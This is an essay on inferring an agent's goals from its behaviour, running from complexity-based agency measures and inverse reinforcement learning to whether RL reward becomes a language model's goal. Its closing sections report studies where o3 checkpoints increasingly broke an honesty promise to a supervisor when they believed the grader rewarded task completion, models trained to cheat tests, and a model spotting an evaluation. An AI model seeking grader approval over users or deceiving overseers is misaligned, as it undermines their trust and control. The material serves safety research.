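The minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π. K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, however long it takes to run. M is a universal machine, in effect a programming language. It determines the prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs in that language. A language that strongly favoured the green-light world would take about 1,000 bits to describe, so using it would give the twitches no advantage.

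This version gives an infinite score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts perfectly on such a prior, because no computable policy can match it. A computable policy's score can exceed the policy's complexity by at most a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore interprets g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

### A rock, a lookup table and a chess program

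A rock does nothing, whatever happens to it, and this policy takes only a few bits to describe. Since the policy does at least as well as itself, the rock's score can't exceed those few bits.

A lookup table with a million random bits is complex, but its complexity serves no simple goal. A utility function that rewards following the table also takes about a million bits, so the difference between the two lengths is close to zero. For a short utility function, some short policy will almost certainly do as well as the table. But a table that lists the moves of a good chess program scores the same as the program, because both versions of the definition depend only on what the policy does, not on how a system stores it.

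The chess program itself is a harder case, because a perfect player gets a low score if computation isn't counted. Such a player needs only the rules, the definition of winning and a routine that searches every line of play. The rules and the definition of winning are also part of the prior and the utility function, so they cancel out, leaving only the short search routine. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader raises this problem for explicit optimisers in general, and Kosoy replies that the version that doesn't count computation is only a toy model.

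Counting running time as well as program length changes the result. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess, so searching them all would add about 400 bits if each doubling of time adds one bit. A practical engine avoids most of this search by using stored knowledge, which makes its program longer. If no policy that plays as well has a much lower total for length and running time than exhaustive search, a strong engine could score up to about 400 bits, while the rock would still score almost nothing. Halving the number of bits added per doubling of time would halve the engine's maximum score.

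### Languages and proofs

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A built-in command for planning makes agents easy to describe as devices, and a one-bit command that prints a certain lookup table makes that table simple. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so switching languages changes lengths by at most the length of a translator.

Kosoy's g also changes by at most a constant when the choice of language changes. This improves on an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. With a contrived choice of language, the best agent by that measure can be one that always repeats the same action, because the measure then gives heavy weight to environments where any other action leads to disaster.

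But a constant can still be large. If a translator takes 1,000 bits, the engine's score of 400 bits could fall to zero in another language. The score is therefore informative only if it is much larger than the differences between reasonable languages. Agreeing on a language beforehand at least prevents an observer from choosing one to suit the result.

Computing the score is a more serious obstacle. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and as Kosoy notes, expected performance under the later version's prior is uncomputable too. An observer can show that a system scores low for a proposed goal by finding a short program that does as well. Showing that the score is high requires proving that no such program exists, which is usually infeasible. If the complexity measure counts every resource a program uses, an observer could in principle find a policy's complexity by trying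 every program within a given resource limit, but this would take far too long for any interesting system.

### Is a trained network ever the shorter description?

It is fairer to compare the description "GPT-OSS-20B takes the shortest route to the goal square" with the shortest direct description of the model's moves on the grid than with its weights. The model has about 20 billion parameters, which take tens of billions of bits to write out, so the goal description is far shorter than the weights, even with a planner included. But the weights also determine how the model writes poems and answers questions, not just how it moves on a grid.

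The model's MEG in the densest mazes is about 0.38 nats per move, so someone who knows the best move can record each actual move in about 0.55 fewer bits than someone who is guessing. If the goal and the planner take 300 bits to describe, the savings offset those bits after about 540 moves. However, a short list of habits, such as a preference for moving right, might compress the moves further. Nobody has found a short utility function that accounts for everything the model does.

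The length of a network's weights can also greatly overstate its complexity. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. Given enough computing power, a short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed can rebuild its network. The goal of winning at Go is therefore much simpler to describe than the network only if the observer counts the computation used in training as well as the length of the program. Language models are different, because the program would also have to include their training text, which would take an enormous number of bits to describe.

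### Measures without a programming language

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposes measuring an agent's intelligence before looking for its goal. She counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, such as gathering energy, which help with almost any final goal. An agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would both gather energy, so neither counts as stupid for failing to make the other's product. If agents of the same design are equally intelligent, whatever still varies between them is a candidate for their goal.

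For example, suppose an agent chooses between two final states, left and right, and values its starting state at the higher of their values. The values of left and right can be anything, so they act as the agent's utility function, even though no separate component stores one. This is less clear when states form loops, because their values then depend on each other.

Taylor's measure doesn't require a penalty for complexity, but it does require a list of instrumental goals. A chess program doesn't gather energy, so it would count as unintelligent unless the list included things that are useful within chess. An agent whose goal was to shut itself down as soon as possible would also score badly, however efficiently it did so.

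Xu and Rivera replace program length with probability. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they compare two ways of generating a policy in a Markov decision process: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

Ten states and four actions allow about a million deterministic policies. If the random-reward method produces a particular policy once in 10,000 tries, its G is about 105. To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also use *sparse* reward functions, which assign rewards to only some transitions between states.

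The researchers estimate G by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the random-reward method, G is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.8 means a G of 4. This is much easier than searching through all programs, but the result depends on how the researchers distribute the random rewards, much as Kosoy's result depends on the choice of programming language.

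G is high for a policy that is optimal for many reward functions and low for one that is optimal only for a single unusual reward function, so it also measures something different from the pursuit of one particular goal. It may help to spot behaviour that keeps options open. In the experiments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for ever, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. The classifier could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. In less structured environments, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which made them hard to tell from random ones.

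Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, calculating the training loss on every token (a word or piece of a word), on ten random tokens per text, or on just one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity from one set of problems correctly ranked the three kinds of model on another set. This is weak evidence about goals, because a loss on randomly chosen tokens favors the same predictions, on average, as a loss on all of them. The classifier may have detected how much training signal each model received, or how noisy that signal was, rather than a difference in the models' goals.

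## Can behaviour separate goals from limitations?

An observer who looks for the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can mistake a limitation for a goal. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a jar of sugar water and cannot get out. A wasp that wanted sugar and was good at getting it would drink and leave, so wanting to be in the trap predicts the wasp's behaviour better than wanting sugar. Similarly, a weak chess program that usually loses to a strong one behaves as if it were trying to lose.

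MEG's allowance for limited ability doesn't help here, because with a uniform default and a positive β, a bounded-rational policy never chooses a worse option more often than a better one. Wasps reliably make this fatal mistake, so under MEG it would count as evidence that they want to be in the trap.

The essay proposes to explain an agent's behaviour by its goal, together with limits on how far ahead it can plan and what it can observe, and any false beliefs it holds. Suppose an animal cannot tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. If a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, the animal should avoid both kinds once more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous. To an observer who can tell the berries apart, the animal seems to be refusing good food.

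Assumed constraints can be adjusted to fit behaviour as freely as assumed goals. A wasp that flies into a sugar trap may want sugar and not understand traps, it may fly towards sweet smells out of habit, or it may understand traps and want to be in one.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The free energy model makes this problem precise. Solving its formula for the bounded-rational policy for the utility gives

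U(x) = (1/β) log [P(x) / Q(x)] + constant

This works for any policy P and default Q that give every option a positive probability, and for any nonzero β. An observer can therefore pick any such Q and β and still find a utility function that makes the behaviour optimal.

Suppose a wasp at the mouth of a trap enters 80% of the time and flies past 20% of the time. With β = 1, three defaults lead to three different conclusions:

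| Default (enter / fly past) | Utility of entering minus utility of flying past | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.39 | The wasp wants to enter |
| 80 / 20 | 0 | The wasp has no preference and follows its habit |
| 95 / 5 | −1.56 | The wasp wants to stay out but only partly overcomes its habit |

Watching more wasps at the same trap would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it would not help the observer choose between the rows. The observer has to get the default from another source. The size of β matters less, because doubling β only halves the difference in utility, but its sign does matter, since a β of −1 would reverse every preference in the table.

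### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The free energy model describes an agent's limitations with only a default and a β. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows any limitation. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* p, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, so further observation adds nothing. The observer then has to find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

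Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because the planner can ignore the reward. This matters for building AI systems that help people get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever such a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

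The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help if simplicity means a short program. They give three degenerate pairs that produce any policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
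- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

The degenerate pairs are simple because short programs can compute them from any pair that produces π, including the right one. One program runs the planner on the reward function to get π, and another turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. The shortest description of each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the original pair. This holds even when the original is the simplest pair that produces π, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest.

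Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p treats its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. An agent that skilfully pursues R therefore behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. The second description's two minus signs add only a few bits, and this difference in length can disappear in a programming language whose built-in command is "minimise".

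Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair for a human is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of human planning would have to include the size of each such bias. People disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy itself probably doesn't contain this information.

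The conjecture is less plausible for a chess program, because the shortest way to generate its moves may well include the aim of winning. If so, the right pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, and the program that computes π contains that aim even if the observer counts it as part of the planner.

Penalising running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that always outputs π runs as fast as the policy does. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by fixing the planner in advance, so the length penalty applies to a reward function that copies the policy. If the planner can be anything, it can contain the copy instead.

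Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot provide them. People share many of these assumptions, so almost nobody who sees a wasp drown concludes that it wanted to.

### What if the assumed planner is slightly wrong?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers reward functions from behaviour. Its methods usually assume one of three planners. The first is optimal. The second, called *Boltzmann-rational*, chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, which is calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. The third maximises reward plus the randomness of its own choices, which amounts to the free energy model with a uniform default. This planner takes its own later mistakes into account, so it may prefer a slow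 direct train to a faster route with connections it could miss.

Real agents fit none of these exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows when the mismatch is harmless. Suppose the observer assumes planner f but the agent uses planner g. The observer sees g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The mistake is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as the true R. Provided f recovers the right ranking for agents that do use f, this happens exactly when, for every R, g(R) = f(R″) for some reward function R″ that ranks policies in the same order as R.

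In the wasp example, taking β to be 2 when it is really 1 halves the inferred difference in utility but doesn't change which option is better. Assuming a uniform default when the real one is 95/5 is a more serious error, because it reverses the inferred preference.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard planners tolerate some errors but are very sensitive to others. A small mistake can make the inferred reward function badly wrong if it concerns how the environment responds to actions or the agent's *discount factor* γ, which determines how much less the agent values a reward for each step of delay.

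The mathematics of discounting suggests why. If Φ is any function of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change the ranking of policies. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. But if the observer uses a slightly different discount factor γ′, they no longer cancel for the real agent. Each step leaves (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′), which can outweigh the real reward because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

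Even with the right planner, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward function in the environment where the agent was observed, but that there is no such guarantee in a new environment, where an evaluator most needs to predict what an AI system will do.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

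*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this case under generous assumptions. The observer knows the agent's utility function, the agent maximises it, and the agent correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the training environment. Only the agent's beliefs about other environments are unknown.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called old and new. Among the 40% of training patients with a certain blood pressure, the new treatment always worked and the old one worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The system might still choose the old treatment, because patients whose blood pressure the drug changes may differ from those who already had that blood pressure. In one world model that fits all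 the training data, the new treatment works for 80% of these patients and the old one for 20%. In another that fits the data equally well, the new treatment works for 40% and the old one for 80%. The observer cannot tell which of these models the system has learned, and so cannot predict its choice.

From the data, Bellot and colleagues can still calculate that the system's expected success rate with the new treatment, minus its expected rate with the old one, must be between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out the old treatment if this whole range were above zero. With the same success rates, that would require more than two thirds of the training patients, rather than 40%, to have had the relevant blood pressure.

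Relaxing the assumptions weakens these predictions. If the system treats options as equal unless they differ by more than some amount λ, the whole range has to be above λ. For a λ of 0.1, the two thirds becomes about 73%. The system may also have learned to pursue a proxy that is only correlated with the recorded outcome. If the proxy is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. The data rule out nothing if the observer doesn't know how the proxy and the recorded outcome are related, or if the system knows that its environment has changed but nobody knows how.

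Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of goals and limitations that could explain its behaviour. This is useful for safety testing because an evaluator often needs only to show that a system will avoid one dangerous action, not to predict exactly what it will do.

### When behaviour reveals beliefs

False beliefs can hide a goal as effectively as poor planning can. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens. Alice calls, and her call fits two explanations. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Reading the program behind her choice could show which explanation is right, but only if its variables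 represent what their names suggest.

An observer who knows the goal can do better. Levine describes a method in which an agent chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only when a hidden variable is 1, treatment B can work only when it is 0, and an experimenter varies the probability that it is 1. If the agent switches from B to A when this probability reaches 0.4, it must consider the two treatments equally good at that point. It therefore treats A as 1.5 times as likely to work when the variable is 1 as B is when the variable is 0.

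This calculation assumes the agent values all cures equally. If it valued a cure from treatment A 1.5 times as much as a cure from treatment B, the same switch would mean it thought the treatments equally effective. The experiment measures a combination of belief and utility, and the observer has to know one to find the other.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to agents that pursue long sequences of goals. Planning produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's theorem covers the remaining case, inferring a world model from a policy and its goals.

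They consider an agent that accepts any goal made up of at most n steps and achieves it with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. They prove that the agent's policy determines the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if a transition happens half the time and an agent can handle 101-step goals but succeeds only half as often as possible, the error is at most 0.1. Longer goals reduce it further, so an agent that can pursue long goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it often fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can reveal nothing about these probabilities.

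The theorem recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent believes. An observer who instead assumes that the agent does well according to its own world model can use the same algorithm to recover that model. Either way, the observer has to know the agent's goal already, so the theorem cannot identify an unknown goal.

The assumption of competence is also hard to satisfy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

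Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. The tester asks the agent to make the door open either exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in ten attempts, and the agent's first move commits it to one of the two. As r increases from 0, a perfect agent picks the larger number until the choice is between 3 and 4, when it switches to the smaller. The method uses this switch to estimate the door's probability of opening as 3.5/11, or about 0.32. The estimate is reliable only for transitions that the agent handles well, and the tester can't check this without already knowing the true probability.

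Lu and colleagues tried the method in a simulated maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent consistently found near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly on a whole set of goals, an observer can always construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They therefore make no claim about whether failures outside the tested transitions come from bad planning or false beliefs.

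### Changing the thinking time, the stakes or the environment

An observer who can experiment on the agent can rule out some explanations, for example by giving it more time to think. In the free energy model, this raises β, which moves behaviour away from the default and towards what the agent prefers. If β doubles from 1 to 2, the three explanations of the wasp predict different behaviour. A wasp that wants to enter the trap does so 94% of the time, one with no preference enters 80% of the time, and one that wants to stay out enters 46% of the time.

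The same experiment would help explain GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key. If the detours became rarer when the model had longer to reason, that would suggest they come from habit rather than from a goal of getting the key.

This test assumes that extra time leaves the agent's utilities and default unchanged, and that thinking helps the agent get what it wants. Without the second assumption, the observer could still say that the wasp wants the opposite and that thinking makes it worse at getting it. The second assumption is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, though a fairly safe one for a system that developers have trained to use its reasoning.

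Raising the stakes has the same effect in the formula, because doubling every utility is equivalent to doubling β. But to raise the stakes, the experimenter needs some idea of what the agent values. Adding sugar raises them for a wasp that wants sugar but not for one that only wants to be trapped. The calculation also requires β to stay the same, but in the experiment with red and blue balls, the best-fitting β fell sharply as the reward rose.

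A third option is to change the environment, as many behavioural tests of language models do. If wasps ignore an empty jar but fly to sugar on an open plate, they probably want the sugar and not the trap. The observer has to assume that the wasps' goal and limitations are the same in both places. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an agent's planner is unknown, watching the agent in many environments may not identify its goal, since the planner could behave differently in each one. If the observer knows the planner, however, comparing environments narrows down the possible goals.

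### Inferring a planning budget

Another approach is to assume that an agent uses a particular planning method and infer how much planning it does. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) fits an agent's goal and planning budget at the same time. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star becomes harder to find, even though the route to it is no longer than before, the agent goes to the blue star instead. A limited search can explain this change, but the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice cannot, because it ignores how hard it is to work out an option's value.

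The method requires a planning algorithm that can stop at any point and still give an answer, such as a search that looks one step ahead, then two, and so on. Running the search to a depth of 20 also gives the answers for every smaller depth, so trying many budgets takes little extra computation.

The researchers tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44% of moves in new situations. A Boltzmann-rational model predicted 20%, and its fitted β did not differ significantly between agents that planned one step ahead and those that planned twenty. The gap in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time.

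These agents were also an easy case, since the researchers generated their moves with the same search algorithm that the method assumes. Results with people are better evidence that the method works on real agents. When Jacob and colleagues applied it to human chess games and to a game in which people describe colours to each other, it predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann-rational models did, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill.

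A short planning budget explains the wasp's behaviour well. A search that looks only a step or two ahead finds the sugar but doesn't detect that there is no way out. This also makes a testable prediction that the wasp will enter other dead ends that contain sugar and ignore those that don't. But the explanation assumes that the wasp plans by searching ahead. If it only follows a scent, the method will still return a goal and a budget, but the budget will not measure anything the wasp does.

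## Does training on a reward give a model that reward as its goal?

The developers of a language model know the reward they trained it on, whereas nobody can look up a wasp's goals. Treating the model as a bounded agent with that reward as its utility function would be convenient. The mathematics seems to support this, because a common objective for training language models is mathematically the same as the free energy functional (expected utility minus a penalty for information processing).

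### Fine-tuning as a bounded decision

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then often fine-tune it by *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model produces answers, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which gives the objective

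J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − w KL(π‖π₀)

Here x is an answer, r(x) is its reward, π₀ is the pretrained model and w is the weight of the penalty. This is the free energy functional with r as the utility function, π₀ as the reference policy and w as 1/β. (Papers on language models usually write β for w itself.) The best policy is therefore the bounded-rational one:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/w) / Z

Suppose the pretrained model answers a question with A 10% of the time and with B otherwise. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and w is 0.25. The exponential factor is e⁴, or about 54.6, for A and 1 for B. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 5.46 and 0.9, so the best policy answers A about 86% of the time.

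| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the reference | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Answers A 86% of the time | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's trajectory through a task, with the reward given for the whole trajectory. The proof identifies the ideal policy, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may never reach it.

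The 1.58-nat penalty applies during training, while the algorithm adjusts the weights. It doesn't measure the computation the finished model needs to answer, because the model doesn't start from the 10% habit and move to 86% each time someone asks the question.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) derives the formula without assuming an agent that wants anything. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good. In the example, the prior odds of A are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours A by 54.6 to 1, so the updated odds are about 6 to 1, or 86% again. A smaller penalty means stronger evidence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares having no penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

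We can therefore describe the same policy either as an agent that balances reward against habit or as a predictor that has updated on evidence. Both descriptions give every answer the same probability, so a model's fit to the formula is no reason to prefer the agent description.

### The implicit reward

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be

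r(x) = w log [π(x)/π₀(x)] + constant

"Direct Preference Optimization" uses this *implicit reward* to simplify training. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a standard statistical model assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. The constant in the reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

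In the example, the implicit reward of A minus that of B is 0.25 × [log(0.86/0.10) − log(0.14/0.90)], which is 1, the correct value. But if the developers stop training when the model answers A half the time, the implicit difference is only 0.55. Someone who sees only the two models cannot tell whether training on a large reward stopped early or training on a smaller one finished.

The implicit reward is also too easy to have, because it comes from the same calculation that turned the wasp's behaviour into a utility function. Even a model with scrambled weights has an implicit reward relative to the original model, and the scrambled model is the best policy for that reward.

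### Training without the penalty

The KL penalty matters less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that using it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a set KL divergence from the reference. At the same divergence, training with the penalty earns more of the grader's reward but achieves no more of what the developers want.

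Some developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, have since dropped the penalty. GRPO, an RL algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, originally included it. ByteDance left it out of DAPO, a 2025 variant, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its reference model anyway. The Allen Institute for AI also left it out when training its open model Olmo 3. The leading companies publish too little about their training to show whether their newest models use it.

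Without a penalty, the ideal policy always answers A, like a perfect optimiser, but training stops before the model reaches that policy. In an idealised process, each step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(0.1r) and then rescales. After 40 steps, the factor for A is e⁴ and the model answers A 86% of the time, exactly as it would with a penalty weight of 0.25. The formula can therefore still describe the result, with β reflecting how long training lasted. Real training follows this pattern only roughly, because changing the weights to make one answer more likely also affects the others.

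### Why reward need not be the goal

Even if training reached the ideal policy, the formula would describe only the model's answers to the training questions. It would not specify how the network produces those answers or what it does on other inputs.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimisation target. The reward determines how much the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to an action. The network often never receives the reward as an input, and this process does not require it to have a concept of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) takes up one of Turner's examples, a robot that has learned to grab whatever its trash detector finds near the centre of its view. Such a robot can earn a high reward for tidying without having reward as a goal.

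This shows that a reward doesn't automatically become a model's goal, though it might still become one. A model that works out what the grader rewards and produces it will also score well, so training can strengthen that way of thinking.

Experiments on *goal misgeneralisation* show trained systems competently pursuing something other than what earned them reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

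When reaching the right-hand end of the training levels means getting the coin, a utility function that values the coin and one that values the end assign the same utility to every outcome on those levels. The free energy functional is then the same for both, so optimisation on those levels could not favour the intended utility function.

Rohin Shah and colleagues gave a more striking case in the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner even though it could observe that its reward was negative. An observer who took the training reward as the agent's utility function would have predicted that it would stop following the partner.

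### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Unlike these agents, language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train them, so they could learn to aim at the grader's approval. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims at approval and one that aims to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that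 prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

The documents described only what the grader and users liked, so the copies had no example of a model's response to imitate. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because capable models may recognise that as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 did recognise it as a test and submitted the code that users wanted.

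Giving the grader and users opposite preferences is essential because a model then can't please both. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

The free energy model shows what the comparison reveals. In a choice between two styles, the log-odds of picking the first are the log-odds under the default plus β times the difference in utility. If the model values the grader's approval at g and the users' at d, that difference is g − d for one copy and d − g for the other. Subtracting one copy's log-odds from the other's gives

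Δ = 2β(g − d)

The default cancels out. In the wasp example, the observer could not tell a preference from a habit because the default was unknown. This cancellation assumes that both copies have the same default and the same β, and that they absorbed the two sets of documents equally well.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

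They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from an RL run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference to the grader.

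| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A larger difference could mean that the late checkpoint gave more weight to the grader's preferences, or only that a higher β made it act more consistently on whatever goals it had. The coding results are some evidence against the second explanation. Over 14 coding evaluations, the effect of the grader's preferences on the model's choices tended to increase during RL, while the differences between the effects of other parties' preferences changed relatively little. A general rise in β would have enlarged those differences too, unless they started close to zero.

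Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The pattern may not hold for all models. In a December blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This is one attempt on a different model, so it doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that RL need not produce reward-seeking.

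Approval from the grader is a much better candidate for a goal of the late o3 checkpoint than the coin was for the agent that ran past it. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from another model. In Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

But approval differs from the reward function. The false documents changed what the model did without changing how the real grader had scored o3. An observer who uses the actual reward as the model's utility in the free energy functional will predict that both copies behave alike. To predict the difference, the observer has to give the model a utility for approval and separate beliefs about what earns it.

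The test also can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. Models with these motivations could behave alike when graded but differently when not. Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in conversation.

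### Which traits does training spread?

A trait can become more common in training even if it earns nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor m, then

change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, m)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

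Suppose that half of the pretrained model's A answers contain a joke, compared with a fifth of its B answers. If training raises the share of A answers from 10% to 86% without changing these rates, the share of all answers containing a joke rises from 23% to 46%. An observer who recorded only the jokes and calculated the implicit reward would conclude that a joke is worth about 0.26, although the grader ignores jokes. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

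Reward-seeking can become more common during training because it tends to accompany high scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

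Suppose, for illustration, that training rewards a model 1,000 times, and that in each environment the model can succeed either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. With one environment, training can strengthen either approach up to 1,000 times. With 100 environments, it can strengthen each local habit only about 10 times, but it can still strengthen reasoning about the grader up to 1,000 times.

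An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result and relates it to how common reward-seeking is at the start. Reward-seeking that starts out ten times rarer can still come to dominate if the variety of training increases by a roughly constant factor.

Training in varied environments favours behaviour that is useful in many of them. This includes reward-seeking, but also arithmetic and, at least where graders are accurate, doing what the user asked. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest effort mainly where a grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit.

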